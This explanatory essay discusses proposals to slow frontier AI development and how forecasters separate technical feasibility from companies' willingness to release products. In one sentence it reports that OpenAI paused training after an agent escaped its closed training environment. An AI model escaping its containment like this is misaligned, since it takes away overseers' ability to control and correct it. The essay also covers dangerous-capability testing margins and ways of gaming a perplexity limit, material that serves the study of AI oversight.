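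Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. He calls the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't check.

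### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in this model, Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

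The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic's staff keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use everything they have found since November. The new model will arrive later than planned but should be better than the one it replaces.

Anthropic mostly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime, and they already have a model that is nearly as good. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, the formula above gives a loss of 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days, for six weeks without it. The 6% is only an illustration, but any estimate of two to three days implies that Anthropic recovers about 94% of the lost time, which is close to the full catch-up in the first of Stein-Perlman's two models.

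This assumption may be too strong. Researchers learn things from a large training run that they can't learn from small experiments, and Anthropic will learn them six weeks later. If computing mattered more than the forecasters think, the delay would be closer to six weeks. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow it for longer than the pretraining delay does.

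Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they measure different things. A six-week delay is long in a race for customers, and it gives the security team more time before it has to protect a stronger model. But it has much less effect on when AI becomes dangerous.

Although the 14-day wait is shorter, it has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for the waits, assuming companies continue them, and a rougher estimate for a cap on computing.

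| Restraint | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |
| At most 15% of computing on capabilities research | about a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very fast |

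Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate when AI would become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. A 14-day waiting period delayed this by 37 days, and a 60-day period by 126. They give the same reason, that research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

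Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. If research stopped completely during each wait, six waits would total 84 days, so Gould and Bostock's 37 days are less than half of what a complete halt would achieve.

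All these estimates depend on the project's view that AI is already speeding up research a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress substantially. They cite an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times. The medians also come from very wide distributions, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

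The cap on computing delays progress more because it leaves researchers with less computing to use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that any real slowdown must either reduce an input, such as computing or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% would cut the computing available for this research by more than three-quarters, but the company could switch those chips back once the cap ended. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap, which works immediately, with a lag on using new models, which has more lasting benefits.

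### OpenAI's proposed limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. It doesn't say where the first limit would be set, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

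By its own account, OpenAI had already stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, when an agent got out of the closed environment it was being trained in. The company wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They expect this to create a significant overhang. Companies would still have an incentive to look for better algorithms and would accumulate discoveries they couldn't use. A rival might steal those discoveries, or a company that broke the limit might quickly return to something close to the old trend.

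They still support the proposal. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first, and that a lasting or gradually loosened limit might never release the stored progress suddenly. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They think almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. Even waiting before using new models for research builds up abilities that the laboratory has created but not used. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers such a wait partly because delaying training would let algorithmic improvements accumulate.

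Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would catch this trick, though perhaps not subtler ones. Kaplan adds that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. This is a more plausible form of the worry about diverted effort, because reinforcement learning already works and laboratories could do more of it. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can automate AI research.

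### When slowing down is good business

Companies will probably keep up a slowdown for longer if it also suits them commercially. Thompson (2026) wrote *Frontier Overhangs* in September in response to Amodei's first essay on pacing. He believes that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but argues that slower progress at the frontier would also help the leading laboratories. Models have improved so fast that several overhangs have formed, and slower improvement would give the laboratories time to reduce them.

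One such problem concerns the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Thompson had predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would earn high profits by building the model and harness together. He has since become less sure, because he built a harness himself and Microsoft now uses its own with models from several companies. If customers can easily switch models, a lab has good reason to want time to build products that are harder to replace.

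Anthropic's share price gives this view weak support. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the measures. Investors evidently didn't regard the measures as a serious loss, but a share price can rise in one morning for many reasons. The commercial motive also has limits, because each leader is still tempted to break a slowdown that helps the leaders as a group. OpenAI's request for shared rules reflects that problem.

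### Why a jump in ability need not mean a jump in effects

The early-release argument assumes that a jump in what AI can do will quickly change society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, and both from getting people and organisations to use those products well. The last step depends on training, law, habits and the redesign of work, and better models don't necessarily speed these up. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange buildings and jobs around them.

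Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, hospitals and courts would take years to adopt a model that was two years ahead of trend, and the jump would be much less of a shock than the third step of the argument implies.

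But slow adoption also gives developers a reason to release early. If institutions need ten years to adapt and can't start until they have a system to use, holding it back for two years means they finish two years later. Institutions can be slow to adopt released systems while developers withhold another, and ending either delay doesn't end the other.

Some users also don't have to wait for institutions. A laboratory can put a new model to work on AI research the day it finishes training, which is why Amodei wants a waiting period there. Criminals don't wait for institutional approval either. When a model such as Claude Mythos Preview finds software flaws, the organisations that run the software still have to install the fixes. Slow institutions therefore make a sudden jump more dangerous in computer security, because attackers can use a new ability before defenders have finished responding.

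## How forecasts have fared when people held back

Forecasting an AI product requires judging both whether the technique will be good enough and whether a company will be willing to sell it. A forecast can be wrong about either, and it is hard to tell which unless the forecaster wrote down their reasoning in advance. Existing records contain many errors about technique, mostly because forecasters expected too little. Few forecasters stated their views on willingness separately, but one who did has also explained where he went wrong.

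### Gwern Branwen's list from May 2022

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2020 that AI models would keep improving as developers made them larger. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, his *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* listed what he expected over the next two years. An outside evaluation of the list followed in October 2024, and Branwen has added his own verdicts in brackets, some dated 2025. The verdicts below are his.

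Branwen thought that voice synthesis was nearly solved and that video mostly needed engineering and computing power. On music, he wrote that "someone is going to get around to generating music too". Suno opened its website 19 months later, and in a note Branwen adds that Suno and Udio "of course got sued". His remark implied that generating music needed someone to take it on rather than a new discovery. That was mostly right, although Google had not yet published the method that made MusicLM's songs coherent.

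His other technical forecasts had mixed results. He was largely right that neural networks would take over the analysis of data in tables. He also expected the largest image models to resist pictures altered to fool them, but by 2025 nobody had shown this, partly because researchers had turned to smaller models. He still thinks models could learn continuously while in use, but says nobody does this in practice.

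Branwen predicted that the largest companies would be "too terrified of PR" to give the public direct access to their models. He expected them to use the models out of sight, for example to rank search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. He now calls this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT panicked the large companies into "removing all the guardrails".

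That verdict is a little too harsh. Although Google opened Bard to the public ten months after the forecast, it blocked vocals in its music trial, and OpenAI still limits who can clone a voice. Start-ups did lead in songs, cloned voices and personal agents. Branwen was wrong about chatbots, the most important product on his list, but closer to right about the others.

He doesn't blame himself for the error, because he thinks such shocks are impossible to predict. Nobody inside or outside OpenAI knew that a somewhat better InstructGPT with a convenient web page would become so popular, and he adds that the same effect might have required GPT-4. This is a good defence of getting the date wrong, but a weaker one of expecting no such shock within two years. OpenAI had planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4 anyway, so Google would probably have faced a strong public rival by the spring of 2023.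 An outsider couldn't have known about that plan, but could have allowed for the chance that one of several capable laboratories would launch a chatbot first.

Branwen gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident he was. Forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Branwen had been 95% sure that the giants would hold back, his forecast would have scored 0.90. At 60% it would have scored 0.36, not much worse than the 0.25 he would have got for a forecast of 50%.

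Branwen had also expected DeepMind to continue its work on Gato, a 2022 model that used one network to play games, chat and control a robot arm, and he hoped for a larger version. By his account, that research ended when Sundar Pichai responded to ChatGPT by merging Google's two AI laboratories and putting DeepMind to work on a competing language model. A launch can therefore speed up one kind of product while delaying another that the same people would have built.

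### Two years and twenty years

Branwen ends his list by arguing more generally that few people will pull the pieces of a project together, finish it and ship it. Others get 90% of the way, and then a manager cancels the project, the lawyers take a year to approve its release, a key engineer leaves for a start-up or a small bug ruins the results. He concludes that most things a reader can imagine will happen within 10 to 20 years, but most won't happen within two, "and not for any good reasons".

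A two-year forecast should often give a release a low probability, even when the method works and nobody objects to it. If a feasible project has a steady 10% chance of reaching the public each year, the chance is 19% within two years, 65% within ten and 88% within twenty.

Branwen also distinguished delays that people can make up later from those they can't. If investors lose interest or a key person leaves, he expected chips to keep improving in the meantime and create an overhang. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would stop that improvement too. His closest example is the flooding in Thailand that interrupted hard drive production. Prices never returned to the earlier trend, because the industry had lost the production experience that would have lowered costs.

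### The Top 40 question

Katja Grace, who led the study of jumps in 38 technologies, has also surveyed AI researchers about when machines will reach various milestones. In the 2016 round, she, Salvatier and colleagues asked when AI could compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The system had to produce the complete song as an audio file, not just as written notes for a band to play.

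*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the final report on the later rounds by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. It then tells respondents, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." So a researcher who expected fear of the record labels to keep every large company out of music for a decade should have given the same date as one who expected an immediate launch.

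| Survey round | Researchers | Date with an even chance of a Top 40 song |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, of whom 38 answered this question | 2026 or 2027, depending on the calculation |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 |
| 2023 | 2,778, with about 250 answers per task | within ten years, and probably somewhat sooner than in the 2022 round |

The 2016 round has two dates because the survey asked the question in two ways. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of ten years, while those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of only 27.5%. Grace and colleagues combined both groups and got 11.4 years, or late 2027. The dates of 2026 and 2029 come from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the first two rounds. For 2023, the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) reports an expected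 wait about 2.6 years shorter than in 2022, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

How accurate these dates were depends on what counts as "good enough". "Rubberz", apparently the work of a music generator, reached number 58 in the United States in 2026. If only a Top 40 entry counts, the date forecast in 2016 is arriving about now, and the 2029 date could still prove right. If number 58 is close enough, the task was probably feasible by 2025, because the definition allows a laboratory up to a year to do the work. That would make the 2016 answers one or two years too late and the 2022 answer about four years too late.

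The more generous reading fits the question better, because a hit also needs promotion and a performer people like. It still involves some guesswork, since Fenix Flexin already had listeners and nobody knows how the same recording would have done under an unknown name.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 pushed the date back by three years, even though OpenAI's Jukebox had shown in the meantime that a network could generate singing. Alexander gives good reasons not to read much into this. The same group expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a champion in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

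Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten, rather than working out a date. Their dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 rounds if they always gave the same number, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind. The date for the median milestone moved three years, as did the date for the Top 40 song. This habit did no visible harm in 2016, when the tasks that sounded moderately hard were several years away, but by 2022 some of the same tasks were months away.

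Respondents may also have had trouble ignoring whether people would be willing to use AI. Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may have answered a separate question, about automating all jobs, as if AI had to be in use, contrary to the wording. The same could have happened with the question about songs, though nothing in the published answers shows it. The simplest explanation for the 2022 date is that respondents misjudged the technology.

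### How forecasters have judged technique

Most AI forecasts that have been scored are about benchmarks, the standard tests that laboratories use to compare models. A company can publish a test score without releasing the model, so reluctance to release products affects these forecasts much less than it affects forecasts of launches.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on past questions, predicted that the best model would solve about 13% of the competition problems in the MATH test by June 2022. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports that the result was 50%, achieved by Minerva, a model Google did not offer to the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH and on tests of general knowledge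 and reading. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI research, found that forecasters in a tournament on the site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark progress, despite cash prizes.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that people filled in beforehand. According to the summary in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters were on average about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Revenue depends on which products companies sell and how many people pay for them, so a forecaster can judge the models correctly and still get revenue wrong.

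*What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021, seems to show a similar pattern. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* used one of OpenAI's reasoning models to extract and grade the scenario's predictions for 2022 and 2023. The evaluator had the impression that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about effects on society, and that the scenario was too pessimistic about what AI could do. This is one reader's impression of one scenario, so it is only weak evidence.

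Alexander also cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on all questions but only 0.88 on the AI ones. One of the AI questions was whether Google or DeepMind would release an API for a large language model before April. A forecaster could know everything about Google's models and still get that wrong, so a lower score on such questions doesn't show that AI research itself is harder to predict.

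A forecaster can judge whether AI will be able to do a task by extending past results or by asking what the task requires. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending a trend works well for tasks AI can already do a little, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could do, which didn't mention answering questions, programming or generating images. To forecast new abilities, he would start with the data, computing power and training signals a task needs, using the human brain as proof that the task is possible.

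Erdil's method would have given a fairly early date for generated songs if applied in 2022, since the recordings and computing power were available. The method doesn't account for whether a company will use those recordings, so a forecaster has to add that separately.

### Multiplying feasibility by willingness

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a capability is feasible by the end of next year, and a 30% chance that someone then ships it in time. The chance that the public gets it by then is

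0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24%.

The forecaster has to estimate the 30% on the assumption that the capability is feasible, or they will count the technical risk twice. They should also allow for timing, because a company that can build something in January has far longer to ship it that year than one that can't build it until November.

If nobody has shipped the product by the deadline, it may still be feasible. With a for the chance of feasibility and b for the chance that someone ships a feasible product, the chance that it was feasible all along is

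a(1 − b) / (1 − ab).

In the example this is 0.56 / 0.76, or about 74%. The estimate has fallen only slightly from 80% after a year without a product, because most of the time nobody would have shipped one anyway. If companies had been eager and b had been 90%, it would have fallen to 29%. The absence of a product is strong evidence against a technique only when capable companies want to sell it. So the late arrival of reasoning models suggests technical trouble or neglect, but the absence of a face-search app from Google suggests neither.

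The chance of shipping can also change for every company at once. Suppose a forecaster now asks about five large companies separately and gives each a 30% chance of shipping the capability if it is feasible. The 30% averages two situations. There is a 20% chance that a newcomer launches something popular, after which each large company is 90% likely to follow in time. Otherwise, each has a 15% chance.

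| | Feasible | Ships if feasible | Feasible and shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No popular launch by a newcomer | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| A popular launch by a newcomer | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Average before anyone knows | 80% | 30% | 24% |

The newcomer's launch makes each company six times as likely to ship a feasible capability as in a year without one, although none of their models has improved. Because a launch would affect all five companies at once, the chance that at least four of them ship the capability is about 19%, compared with about 3% if they decided independently. Branwen's forecast failed in this way. He made one judgement about the giants' fear of publicity, and ChatGPT made it wrong for several of them within months.

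Forecasting becomes easier once somebody has put a method to use. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, a forum post, lists as correct a January 2024 forecast that a music app, "probably Suno", would go viral and reach a million users by July. Suno's website had opened the month before, so the forecaster no longer had to guess whether anyone would risk a lawsuit by launching one.

### Safety margins for later improvements

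Companies that test a new model for dangerous abilities face a version of the feasibility problem, because a better scaffold may later let the model do what it failed to do in the tests.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, dealt with this by leaving a margin. Its warning tests were meant to trigger while a model still had about a sixth of the "effective compute" of a dangerous one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic committed to repeating the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months in case fine-tuning or tools had improved.

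Compute-equivalent gains give a rough idea of how much that margin could absorb. A new technique worth a factor of five would just fit within a margin of six. But if the company had already scaled up fourfold since the last test, the combined increase would be a factor of 20. Many of the techniques Davidson and colleagues examined were worth more than five, at least on the tests that suited them. The three-monthly tests were therefore important to the policy because they could catch a new technique before the next large increase in scale.

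In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic loosened the schedule in October 2024. The second version of its policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It also called for staff to forecast informally how much further work might raise the results before the next round of tests. The third version, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular risk reports than on fixed multiples of compute. A written judgement can cover things a compute multiple misses, such as a scaffold that helps only with hacking, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

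None of these margins covers changes in willingness. A company can accurately estimate what its model could do with better tools and still be surprised when a rival releases a similar model without safeguards.

### Practical rules for forecasters

The first rule is to write down separate probabilities for feasibility and release, each with a date. For feasibility, it helps to ask which inputs are missing and what a well-funded team could do within a year. For release, a forecaster should list every organisation that could act, and note why each is waiting. Different reasons end in different ways:

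| Reason for waiting | Example | What could end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of copyright claims | Google's MusicLM | a licensing deal, a court ruling, or a newcomer that accepts the risk |
| Fear of bad publicity | Google's LaMDA | a rival's popular launch |
| Fear of misuse | OpenAI's Voice Engine | better safeguards, or rivals that already sell the same thing |
| Doubt about demand | chatbots before ChatGPT | unexpected use by developers or early customers |

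The list will always be incomplete, because some of the organisations that matter don't exist yet. Departures from large laboratories are one of the better warnings, as with LaMDA's creators. Early funding rounds and long waiting lists can also help, though neither would have revealed OpenClaw. A sensible forecaster therefore reserves some probability for an unknown newcomer, and more when the method is public and cheap to run.

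Forecasters need to forecast court rulings separately. Suppose a cautious company has a 60% chance of launching a song generator within a year if an American court accepts Suno's fair-use defence, and a 10% chance if the court rejects it. If both rulings are equally likely, the forecast today is 35%. On the day of the ruling it should move to 60% or 10%, even though the company's model hasn't changed. A forecaster who has worked out both figures in advance can update at once and won't mistake a legal change for a technical one.

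It also helps to decide beforehand what will count as success. Someone writing about generated songs in 2022 could have predicted separately that a laboratory would be able to build a good generator, that a company would sell one, and that one of its songs would enter the American Top 40. The first two predictions would have come true by the end of 2023, long before any generated song came close to the Top 40.
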